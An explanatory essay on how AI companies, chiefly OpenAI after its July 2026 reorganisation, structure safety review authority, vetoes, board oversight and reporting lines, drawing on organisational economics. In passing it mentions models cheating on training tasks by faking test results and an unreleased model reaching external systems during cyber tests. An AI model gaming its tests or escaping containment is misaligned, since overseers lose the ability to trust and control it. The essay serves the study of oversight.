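# Chief research officers, reporting lines and the authority of safety reviews at AI companies

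## Who reviews, who decides and who reports to whom

A chief research officer is the executive who runs the teams that develop an AI company's new models. Mark Chen holds that post at OpenAI. In July 2026 he told staff that the company's safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Glaese reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* in aidatumpoint, a small newsletter. The people who judge whether a model is too dangerous to release therefore work, a few levels down, for the executive whose job is to produce it. It is not obvious that they can still stop a release or a training run.

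A safety review assesses a model's dangers and safeguards before a company decides whether to train, use or release it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation of the public; and loss of human control over a model. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

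Most reviewers work for the company that built the model. Their reporting line is their relation to the manager who sets their work, their pay and whether they keep their jobs. Under dual reporting, one person answers to two superiors. A head of safety, for example, might take daily direction from the chief research officer and report findings to a committee of the board. How much protection this gives depends on what the second superior controls. A committee gives substantial protection if nobody can dismiss the head of safety without its consent, but little if it only hears a briefing every few months.

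### The executives

OpenAI expanded Chen's role in March 2025. In OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025), its chief executive, Sam Altman, said Chen would push the frontier "in capability and safety" and tie research closely to product development so that results would reach products faster. These aims usually agree, but they conflict when a safety finding would delay a product, and one person then has to trade them off.

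OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has a senior say in the direction of its research. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls the results from mid-2023 that convinced him that OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models, and calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination. He helped originate the technology and, under guidelines that OpenAI published that September, is one of the people who can refuse a training run.

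The Next Web reported that Johannes Heidecke was OpenAI's head of safety systems from 2024 until the July reorganisation, and that his work covered model alignment, reward systems based on written rules, and tests for dangerous capabilities. Saachi Jain took over as interim head. Glaese, who previously led alignment as a vice president of research, is above her, according to ThePrint's *OpenAI safety chief Johannes Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle* (2026). A vice president of research and safety manages people on both teams. If the safety team wants another two weeks of testing and the research team wants its computers back, she can settle the matter before Chen, Altman or the board learns of the dispute.

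None of these people is a chief risk officer, an executive role common at banks. A chief risk officer oversees a company's risks but does not run the business that creates them.

### Four kinds of work under one name

"Safety" refers to several kinds of work at AI companies, so news that "safety now reports to research" can mean different things. Alignment research aims to make models do what their developers and users intend. Dangerous-capability testing measures what a model could do if someone misused it or if it acted on its own, such as helping a novice make a known pathogen. Product safety protects the people who use the product, including teenagers. Security keeps intruders away from the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and, increasingly, keeps the model inside its test environment.

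A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a model that follows instructions faithfully may still be very good at hacking. Yet OpenAI's *Safety* news page groups a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads under the same label as new protections for teenagers.

The teams can also sit in different parts of the organization. OpenAI's framework lists a head of safety systems, a head of preparedness and a chief information security officer separately. "Preparedness" is the company's word for work on severe risks, including dangerous-capability testing. After the July change, the company still had a head of preparedness, whom it had hired earlier in the year, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says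 the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Security may have a separate reporting line to the chief executive. According to intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, a second-hand account of reporting by The Information, safety reports to Chen and security reports to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman reports to Altman, according to The Information's organisation chart, updated in July 2026. If both accounts are right, a security officer's objection could reach the chief executive without passing through the research organisation, but an alignment researcher's could not.

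### From training plan to release

A model built at OpenAI in late 2026 is a convenient example because the company has published more than most about the steps its models go through. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment.

Much of the concern over training runs involves reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that no frontier run of this kind should continue without structured safety documentation. OpenAI describes a full "safety case" as an aspiration. A safety case is an argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those engineers prepare in aviation or nuclear power.

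*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. The safety case must cover how training will discourage bad behaviour, how the sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) will contain the model, and how monitors will watch it. A second person then looks for flaws in the argument and separately estimates the risk in a dissent report, which the training team must answer. Next, the case goes to senior leaders, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run. *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (凤凰网, 2026) lists the same three posts.

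At this step, the training side produces most of the evidence, the author of the dissent report challenges it, and the senior leaders decide. Neither Chinese account names anyone who can overturn a veto. The Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that oversees safety decisions at OpenAI, has access to the file, which is useful, but it has no vote. Among the veto holders, the research head has an obvious interest in going ahead, and the head of safety reports to a vice president of research. The head of safety's veto still has value because one refusal is enough, but the person most likely to refuse has to do so against their own managers.

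OpenAI adds a check that depends less on someone having the courage to intervene. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the affected run pauses automatically. The performance reviews of senior leaders responsible for a run also hold them accountable for its safety case and any incident. OpenAI was still introducing this whole procedure in late September 2026, so it is evidence of what the company intends, but not yet of how people behave when a veto would be expensive.

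Next, under OpenAI's framework, staff run automated evaluations that stand in for real dangers. They treat the results as a lower bound on what the model can do, because better tools or prompting may draw out more. Experts then attack the model by hand, and outside evaluators may run longer studies. Whether the model has crossed a capability threshold (a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards or a halt) is a "holistic judgment" based on all this evidence. That judgment leaves room for discretion, so it matters who makes it. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold only because it could not rule that out.

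OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 1, 2026, describes a case where testing changed the requirements. OpenAI had thought that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, and after more evaluations it concluded that Astra did. This meant that Astra, with the right tools, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The designation required stronger safeguards.

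Outsiders now produce some of the evidence too. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring in a secure environment on its premises. Their role as assessors does not give them a say in the decision.

Then employees start to use the model, often well before any customer does. Fewer rules cover this step. OpenAI's framework applies to released models, and to internal use only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. A model whose remaining risk is acceptable "may be approved" for internal use, but the wording doesn't specify by whom. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one decision at this step. Staff with limited access to a model for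 long tasks saw failures that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

Companies differ in when they complete outside tests. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company said it had completed all its outside tests on scheming, situational awareness and cyber-offence before broad internal use, while another said it had finished its outside tests only afterwards. These answers are self-reported and date from July 2025, but they show that a model "tested before release" can be used by staff for months before the outside tests are done.

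The chain of authority is clearest for release decisions. According to a Bloomberg story carried by The Edge Singapore, OpenAI's original 2023 rules said the preparedness team was to send a monthly report to an internal safety advisory group, which would send recommendations to Altman and the board. Altman and his leadership team would decide, and the board could reverse their decision. The Safety Advisory Group still makes recommendations in 2026. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI's framework bars release until further safeguards reduce it. If the risk is acceptable, the company must write down why, including what would make that reasoning fail. For European purposes, the board of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversees these risks.

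The power to overrule managers ultimately rests with whoever chooses the board. At Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters after the company's stock market listing in November 2026, but an independent trust can appoint a majority of the directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

### Release decisions and research decisions

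A release decision is a decision to offer a model to people outside the company. A research decision is a decision to start, continue or stop a training run, a test or the use of a model inside the company. Authority over one kind of decision does not necessarily include authority over the other. For example, a reviewer may be able to veto launches but have no say over what the company trains or which models its staff run internally. A chief scientist who can halt a training run may have no formal role in a launch.

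Some harm also happens before release, so even a strong veto over launches cannot prevent it. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cybersecurity tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Outsiders can see decisions about releases more easily than decisions about research. A launch has a date, customers and usually a published report on the model. A training run that nobody stopped leaves no public trace unless something goes wrong or the company chooses to talk about it. It would therefore be a mistake to treat evidence about releases as evidence about research.

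The distinction also matters for the July reorganisation. Chen's stated reason was that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. The Next Web summarised critics as responding that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product. Both could be right, because working closely with researchers may well help a safety team change a training plan while it is still easy to change, but may also make it harder for the team to refuse a launch that its colleagues have spent months on.

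### Five tests of independent authority

Independent authority is the power to stop or delay a decision without the consent of those who gain from going ahead. Five questions are a better guide to who has it than job titles are, and they apply to employees, board members and outside assessors.

1. Who appoints and removes the reviewer? In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). One of them, Jasmine Wang, had co-led the programme on safety cases, and the dismissals came less than two weeks after OpenAI published its guidelines on that subject. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, maintain that they had kept to the working norms of the time and that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the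 conduct, management could remove them. Directors are not safe either: most of the OpenAI board members who fired Altman in November 2023 were on their way out when he returned four days later, as Stokel-Walker recalls.

2. Who funds the work? Safety testing needs staff and a great deal of computing power, and training needs the same chips. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to a team called Superalignment, and it dissolved the team in May 2024. A budget that the research side can reclaim gives the research side a quiet way to shorten a review.

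3. What may the reviewer see? A summary by the training team is worth much less than the raw records. Under OpenAI's guidelines, as 卜 reports them, the company should store agents' interactions in a form that nobody can alter, and auditors should get enough access to check whether a safety case holds up.

4. Can the reviewer stop the decision? The Safety Advisory Group recommends. The head of safety, under the September guidelines, can veto a training run. Between these lies the power to delay, which can matter a lot when release cycles are short.

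5. To whom can the reviewer appeal? The appeal has to reach someone who can reverse the decision and who is not the manager the reviewer is complaining about. Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a body called the Mission Advisory Council, but they were writing after their dismissal. The committee does have members who take the danger seriously. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the AI industry, OpenAI included, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

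A bad answer to one of these questions can undermine a good answer to another. On paper, OpenAI's head of safety can veto a training run without anyone's agreement. But the head of safety reports through Glaese to Chen, and unless someone outside that line must approve a dismissal, an executive who cannot overrule the veto may still be able to replace the person who used it.

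## Arguments for separating safety from research and for combining them

A head of safety who can veto a training run but may be fired for it has the right to decide without much control over the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". The two often belong to different people. Shareholders formally control a board, for example, but top executives may dominate it and in turn approve whatever their divisions propose. Subordinates can gain real authority through knowledge, because a boss who knows little about a question will usually accept the advice of a subordinate who knows a lot, as long as the two want roughly the same thing.

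Supporters of either arrangement can point to a weakness in the other. Safety reviewers who work far from research may have the authority to stop a model but know too little to use it well. Reviewers inside research may know a great deal, but they report to someone who is also knowledgeable, has other goals and can overrule them.

### Why overruled reviewers investigate less

Aghion and Tirole model a boss and a subordinate who choose among several projects, with neither knowing at the start what each project would bring. At an AI company, the boss could be the chief research officer and the subordinate a safety reviewer, and the projects could be releasing a model now, adding safeguards first or retraining it.

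The boss gains B if the company takes the boss's favourite course, and the reviewer gains b if it takes the reviewer's. Because their aims partly overlap, the reviewer still expects a fraction β of b from the boss's favourite, and the boss expects a fraction α of B from the reviewer's. A fraction of 1 would mean full agreement. Each then decides how hard to investigate. The reviewer learns the truth with probability e by putting in effort g(e), which rises ever more steeply as e increases, and the boss learns it with probability E by putting in effort G(E).

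A boss who has learned the truth picks their own favourite. A boss who has learned nothing accepts the proposal of an informed reviewer. If both are ignorant, nothing happens. Their expected payoffs are therefore:

- boss: EB + (1 − E)eαB − G(E)
- reviewer: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e)

The reviewer's work affects the outcome only when the boss has not found the answer, which happens with probability 1 − E. So the reviewer keeps investigating until (1 − E)b = g′(e), where g′(e) is the added burden of slightly more effort. The more often the boss will settle the matter alone, the less the reviewer does. For example, suppose the total burden of effort is be²/2, which gives e = 1 − E. The reviewer then finds the truth with probability 0.8 if the boss settles 20% of cases alone, but only 0.4 if the boss settles 60%.

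If the reviewer instead has the formal right to decide, the condition becomes (1 − βE)b = g′(e). With β at 0.5 and E still at 0.6, the reviewer's chance of finding the truth rises from 0.4 to 0.7, because nobody can set the finding aside. But the boss loses control and has less reason to investigate.

This result applies to judgement, not to all checking. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with models of monitoring, in which everyone knows beforehand what counts as misconduct (embezzlement, for example) and more checking makes people behave better. Safety work includes both judgement and monitoring. Checking whether a training team kept its logs is monitoring, and the team will probably keep better logs if someone looks. Deciding whether a strange behaviour in a new model is dangerous takes judgement and initiative, and a reviewer who expects the boss to decide anyway has less reason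 to spend a month on it.

The model also understates the damage a discouraged reviewer can do at an AI company. In the model, ignorance leads to inaction, but at a company with a launch date it more often leads to a launch. OpenAI's rule that a training run pauses when nobody acknowledges a serious alert is valuable because it makes stopping the default.

A veto can also lead a reviewer to investigate less. Aghion and Tirole show that this can happen when a subordinate with the right to decide already knows of an option that suits them well enough but hurts the boss, because that option is always available. For a safety team, the option is a blanket refusal, since a reviewer who is blamed for accidents but never for delays can simply say no. To prevent this, a company can rule out blanket refusals in advance or let the boss block them in defined circumstances. It might, for example, require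 evidence that a model has crossed a capability threshold before a refusal counts.

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that formal authority exists only at the top of a company, because the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. On this view, the veto held by OpenAI's head of safety is a promise that lasts only as long as senior managers think it worth keeping. Reputation gives them some reason to keep it, because reviewers who see managers set aside a colleague's finding will work less hard on the next one. But Aghion and Tirole describe a boss with a reputation to protect as deferring to subordinates on small matters and overruling them on important ones. A company could therefore have a long record of listening to its reviewers and still overrule them the first time a finding threatens a major launch.

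### One manager with two tasks

Even a chief research officer who cares about safety will find the research half of the job much easier to measure than the safety half. New models, test scores and launch dates are easy to count, but it is hard to count the accidents that safety work prevented.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs like this. One of their examples is the proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics of the proposal feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure. In the model, the employer can reward only the measured task. If we leave aside the cost of making the employee bear risk, the best reward for each unit of measured work is:

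B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of measured work, and B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work. The ratio C₁₂ / C₂₂, which comes from the employee's costs of effort, is the amount of unmeasured work the employee drops for each extra unit of measured work.

The best reward for progress depends heavily on that ratio, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose another unit of progress on a new model is worth 10 to the company, and another unit of safety work is worth 15. If each unit of progress displaces half a unit of safety work, the best reward for progress drops from 10 to 2.5. If safety work is worth 25 instead, the best reward is negative, so the company should penalise progress. But if safety work is worth 15 and each unit of progress adds a fifth of a unit of it, the best reward rises to 13.

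The disagreement over combined teams is partly about this ratio. People who favour combining them tend to think that safety and progress support each other. This seems right for much alignment research, since a model that does what its users intend is both safer and easier to sell. But in the last two weeks before a launch, the two seem to conflict, because more testing means a later date.

Holmstrom and Milgrom find that when tasks compete for a worker's attention and the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract is a flat salary with no bonus. An AI company could follow this advice by not tying a research executive's pay to launches, or it could split the job. Even when two workers are identical, the employer does better to give one the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong rewards, and the other the tasks that are hard to measure, with weak rewards. This is the economic case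 for a separate safety team, since the company can then reward the research head for progress without giving that person an incentive to neglect safety.

Finance has a similar problem. Before the 2008 crisis, traders in effect sold insurance against rare events, and the premiums came in long before any losses. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar recount in *Financial Risk Management* that risk managers were supposed to stop their firms from treating all the premiums as income, but failed. *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (2015) reports that most writers on banks still favour a strong and independent risk function.

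One weakness in the argument for splitting the job is that Holmstrom and Milgrom assume an employer can divide tasks in any way it likes, which they admit is often false. A factory worker on piece rates can always work faster by taking less care, and no company can assign the care to a different worker. Much of AI safety is care of this kind. For example, the person who designs a training task has to think about how a model might cheat on it.

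Balmaceda (2011), in *Job Design and Incentives*, finds that firms have less reason to narrow workers' jobs when moral standards motivate those workers. Many safety researchers joined AI companies because they fear what the technology could do. They would probably test carefully under any manager, but the manager would still decide what happens to their findings.

### The three lines model

Banks and many other companies separate those who take risks from those who oversee them and those who audit both, an arrangement called the three lines model. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies the model to AI developers. The first line is the research and product teams, which create the risks and have to manage them. The executive in charge of research or product bears final responsibility for this work. The second line is risk managers and lawyers, who both help and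 challenge the research teams. Their chief risk officer reports to the chief executive and to the board's risk committee. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management, checks the work of the other two lines and reports to the board.

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues that companies need auditors as well as a chief risk officer because the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, while the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report. Directors work part-time and get most of their information from executives. The people who build a model often also run its tests, and because they want to release it soon, they may play down a worrying result without noticing. Auditors could sit in on discussions of test results, check whether the company follows its own frontier safety framework, and hear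 from employees who are afraid to complain to their managers.

Schuett acknowledges that audits have drawbacks. An audit that found flaws in the company's risk assessment could delay a release by weeks or months. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and few people know both auditing and AI.

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the University of California, Berkeley, adopts the same model but defines the reporting lines more clearly. The head of research reports to the chief executive, the chief risk officer to the board or its risk committee, and the head of internal audit to the board or its audit committee. A chief executive who wants to launch therefore cannot hold back the risk team's report from the board.

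The two versions disagree about whether technical safety researchers should join the risk team. Barrett and colleagues allow it. Schuett thinks companies should generally avoid it, and notes that safety research teams rarely see risk management as their job. His version makes responsibilities clearer, but it could leave the chief risk officer with lawyers and risk managers who cannot tell a good test of a model from a bad one. Schuett reports that Arndorfer and Minto criticized risk teams in banking for lacking the skill to challenge traders, and for being so close to the people chasing profits that they picked up their appetite for risk. Moving an AI company's best safety researchers into the risk team reduces the skill problem, while leaving them in research makes excessive closeness to the people chasing profits more likely.

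Under either version, some safety staff can work for the chief research officer. Someone in research has to be responsible for the risk, and OpenAI's vice president of research and safety could well be that person. This becomes a problem if nobody outside research also judges the result. Asking whether safety should sit inside research is therefore slightly misleading, because a company can keep the people who make models safer in research and have others outside it decide whether the models are safe enough.

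There is little evidence that the three lines model works. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. But Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk. The closest was a survey of 37 heads of internal audit in Germany, which found that managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units did. That survey covered auditing rather than the whole model, and it measured perceived rather than actual risk. The model may be popular only because regulators recommended it after the 2008 crisis.

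### The case for combining the teams

Much of what makes a model safe happens before anyone reviews it. Developers choose the training tasks, decide which behaviour to reward, and may or may not notice when the model finds a way to cheat. A safety researcher who works with the training team may see on the first day that a task rewards the model for faking its test results, and fix the task that afternoon. A separate reviewer may find the same behaviour two months later in the finished model. By then, fixing it could require another training run, and the company may have promised the model to customers.

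Timing also affects how much authority a safety team needs. Getting a finished model retrained, which is expensive, takes far more authority than getting approval early in development for a change that takes an afternoon. Early involvement can therefore make up for a weak position in the organisation chart, and this is the best argument for putting safety under the chief research officer. Giving safety work an earlier role was also Chen's stated reason for the July merger.

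Reviewers who work on models also understand them better. A test covers only what its author thought of, and OpenAI's staff found failures that the tests had missed by using a model for long tasks. People who build models tend to know which odd results are noise and which tests a model can pass for the wrong reasons. Comparing internal with external auditors, Schuett says that outsiders may lack context, that companies hesitate to show them sensitive projects, and that an audit captures only one moment. A safety team in a separate department has milder versions of all three problems.

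Researchers may also withhold information from a reviewer they regard as an opponent. In Aghion and Tirole's model, someone without the right to decide shares what they know with the decision-maker if they expect to gain more from a well-informed decision by that person than from having their own proposal go through. Suppose a safety reviewer holds the veto and a training engineer has noticed something odd. If the two disagree about most things, the engineer does better to keep quiet. A powerful and distant safety team could therefore learn less than a weak one that the engineers like. Likewise, a safety researcher who reports to a research boss with different aims may prefer not to mention a half-finished finding.

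Working together may bring the aims of engineers and safety researchers closer, either because the engineers become more careful or because the safety researchers start to care more about the launch. The first would help, but Arndorfer and Minto's complaint about banks suggests that the second happens often enough to worry about.

When OpenAI folded its Superalignment researchers into its wider research arm in 2024, Holmes's *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* took the idea seriously but granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. The critics' best reply is that most of the benefits claimed for a merger do not require a shared boss. A company can seat safety researchers with the training team and give them access to every log while somebody else sets their pay. Supporters of a merger therefore have to explain why the reporting line itself adds anything. They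 could say that people help colleagues in their own department more readily, and that a boss responsible for both goals can settle disputes in a day. Both claims are plausible, though settling disputes quickly is an advantage only if the boss settles them well.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a new model has a dangerous flaw. A safety review helps only if someone finds the flaw and someone acts on the finding. Stulz (2022), in *Risk Management Failures*, makes a similar distinction for banks, where risk managers can measure a risk badly or fail to communicate what they found. The figures below are invented.

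| Arrangement | Chance of finding the flaw | Chance that someone acts on the finding | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined team | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Separate team | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Dual reporting | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

The combined team finds 50% more flaws than the separate team but repairs fewer. This result is sensitive to the share of the combined team's findings that the company acts on. If that share were above 60%, the combined team would repair more flaws than the separate one, since 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Someone who thinks a particular chief research officer would act on 70% of findings should therefore prefer the merger to full separation. Much of the public disagreement may result from different guesses about this number.

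An average can also conceal poor results on the most important flaws. Suppose half of all flaws are cheap to repair and half are expensive, and the combined team gets action on 80% of the cheap ones it finds and 20% of the expensive ones. Its average is still 50%, but it deals with 72% of all cheap flaws and only 18% of expensive ones, while the separate team deals with 54% of each. If the expensive flaws are also the dangerous ones, the combined team is much less effective than it appears from its average.

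The table also understates the case for the combined team because it starts with a flaw that already exists, and safety researchers inside research may prevent flaws from arising. If they prevented about one in six, the combined team would leave no more flaws unrepaired than the separate team, even with the figures in the table. That seems a modest expectation for people who help design the training.

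The two probabilities also affect each other. Reviewers who expect managers to ignore them investigate less, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. If the combined team's chance of finding the flaw fell from 0.9 to 0.7, its overall chance would fall to 0.35. The table covers only missed flaws. False alarms also harm a company, and a separate team with a strong veto and little knowledge of the model may raise them more often.

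### When two superiors help

Dual reporting, in which the head of safety also answers to a board committee or a chief risk officer, is meant to keep most of the information and most of the authority. NASA's separate technical authority similarly gives engineers a second reporting route that bypasses their programme managers. At 0.8 for each step, dual reporting scores highest in the table, and the company would have to act on 71% of the combined team's findings for that team to match it.

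Theory gives some support to the idea. Aghion and Tirole note that when two superiors want different things, one of them is more likely to veto a proposal, and each has more reason to look into the matter personally instead of relying on the other's recommendation. A subordinate also gains real authority if the superiors can intervene only when they all agree. If each of two superiors would independently overrule a given finding half the time, it is overruled 25% of the time when both must agree and 75% of the time when either can act alone. Two companies with the same two reporting lines from the head of safety could therefore treat the reviewer in opposite ways, depending on which rule they follow.

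Two superiors who want the same thing may each leave the checking to the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom find in their model that one person should be responsible for each task, because making two people responsible exposes both to risk without getting more work done. Schuett quotes critics of the three lines model who say more bluntly that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". A clever subordinate can also play the two superiors against each other. This may be welcome when a safety reviewer has a real finding, but the head of a training team can do it too.

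Dual reporting fails most clearly when one superior, such as the chief research officer, controls pay and promotion and the other only hears briefings. The chance that the company acts on a finding might then drop back to 0.5, which gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. This is worse than either simple arrangement, because the company loses some information and its safety reviews gain no authority. With these figures, dual reporting beats a separate team only if the company acts on more than 67.5% of findings.

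Oversight by a board committee can fail even when the committee has a say over pay. Directors who learn about a model only from the research head will tend to approve what the research head proposes. A lack of time makes this worse. Aghion and Tirole show that the sooner a product will become obsolete, the less time a boss should spend checking a proposal before approving it. They add that someone whose proposal would be rejected after a close review might submit it late on purpose, although a wary boss could take the delay as a warning. A committee that receives the safety file two days before launch should probably treat the delay as a warning.

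A company also needs a rule for disagreements between the two superiors, because if work continues in the meantime, whoever wants to go ahead wins by waiting. Projects are also harder to stop once they have begun. When a subordinate may start a project without approval and stopping it would be disruptive, the boss will step in only if the expected harm outweighs the disruption. An objection is therefore more effective before a training run than halfway through, when stopping would waste weeks of work.

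### Predictions that evidence could test

Accidents alone cannot show whether safety should be separate from research. Stulz distinguishes bad risk assessments from decisions that were reasonable at the time but led to losses. Likewise, a release can cause harm after a good safety review, or avoid it by luck after a poor one.

Counting how often managers overrule reviewers can mislead, because people tend not to make proposals they know will fail, as Aghion and Tirole note. If nobody ever overrules a company's safety team, the team may be very strong, or it may be too discouraged to object. Aghion and Tirole suggest also asking employees, looking at who benefits from decisions and finding out whose favor colleagues seek. At an AI company, one could ask whether product managers go to the safety team before or after they set a launch date.

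The theories still make predictions that employees, and sometimes outsiders, could check:

- If combining teams improves information, a company that merges them should change more training plans, find more flaws during training and meet fewer surprises in finished models.
- If combining teams weakens authority, cheap repairs should continue after a merger, but long delays, cancelled releases and halted training runs should become rarer. A count that mixes small repairs with large ones could miss this entirely.
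- After managers overrule a serious finding, reviewers should investigate less and raise fewer concerns, even if the organisation chart stays the same.
- A merger should do more harm where executives' pay depends heavily on launches than where they earn a flat salary.
- Reviews should get shorter as new models replace old ones faster, whoever the reviewers report to.
- Dual reporting should help where a board committee must approve the dismissal and pay of the head of safety. It should make little difference where the committee only receives reports.

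## What company rules say about who decides

A head of safety can refuse more freely if someone outside management must approve their dismissal. A company could write this protection into its frontier safety framework, the published rules for testing its most capable models and responding to dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does not include it. Under that framework, managers choose the reviewers, decide whether to follow their advice and may go ahead without asking for it.

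### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

The second version of the framework, from April 15, 2025, covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). It addresses harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each kind of ability has two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, and a model at the "Critical" threshold creates a new kind of danger.

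Suppose a new model might be able to help someone with basic technical training make a known pathogen. Staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company, reads the report and decides whether the model has reached the High threshold. If the evidence is unclear, the group can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an evaluation by outsiders.

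If the model has reached the threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards too weak and propose better ones.

Its recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", the term Appendix B of the framework uses for the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes the final decision on whether to release the model and accepts whatever risk remains. The board may reverse the decision or order a different course.

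### The group's independence

The five tests of independent authority concern appointment, money, information, the power to stop a decision and the right to appeal. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does worst on appointment. Management appoints the chair and every member. Members serve one-year terms, so a chief executive who is tired of a member's objections can wait for the term to end. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so one appointee could settle the recommendation against the wishes of all the other members. OpenAI expects the chair to rotate, which gives management regular opportunities to choose someone less likely to object.

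In the framework, OpenAI does not name the group's members or reserve seats for people outside research. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, could sit on the group or chair it. Altman could also designate Chen to act as "Leadership". Chen would then appoint the reviewers, receive their advice and decide whether to release models that his own teams had built. The rules allow this, but that is not evidence that Altman has done it. OpenAI could rule it out by adding a sentence to Appendix B.

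The July 2026 reorganisation changed the group's position, although the text stayed the same. Under Appendix B, the group oversees the framework "in partnership with the safety organization leader". That leader could be either Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, or Saachi Jain, the interim head of safety systems, and both now work under Chen.

Management also controls the money, since Appendix B makes Leadership responsible for resourcing the framework and sets no minimum budget. Safety measures can use enough resources to tempt a research executive to cut them. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models used.

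The group's strongest powers concern information. It receives both reports, can request deeper tests and can get independent opinions from outside experts. It approves the threat models, which describe how an ability could lead to severe harm and so determine what staff test for. It also makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. That decision matters because a model outside the framework needs no review under it.

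The group still depends on what other people write down. The Safeguards Report must mention notable limitations in its evidence, but this helps only if the people writing it notice and admit them. The framework gives the group no explicit right to inspect raw records, and many of the people who know a model best work for the chief research officer.

Appendix B allows leadership to decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The group can find that a model is dangerous, but it cannot delay a decision until it finishes its review. If it asks for three more weeks of testing, management can wait or launch the next morning.

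A decent argument for this clause is that an unlimited power to delay would let the group block a release without having to justify a refusal. Under the framework, the group should also recommend actions that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. To do this, it has to say what would fix the problem.

But OpenAI could have prevented stalling without removing all power to delay. It could have given the group ten working days to finish a review and required management to wait that long. It could also have let management proceed at once, provided the board heard the objection first, but Version 2 contains neither rule.

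The group's best hope of appealing a decision is the board's power to reverse it, but the framework gives the group no route to the board. The Safety and Security Committee will have "visibility into processes" and can demand reports. However, if management rejects the group's advice, Appendix B does not require it to tell the committee before a launch. If the committee finds out after the launch, it can still order OpenAI to withdraw a model that runs on the company's own computers, but this would not undo an attack carried out in the meantime.

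Employees have a weaker form of appeal. Any employee can report a possible violation of the framework, and OpenAI promises to track and investigate these reports. However, Appendix B lets the chief executive overrule the Safety Advisory Group, so doing so is not a violation. The complaint would have to concern something else, such as a test that staff skipped or a report they never wrote.

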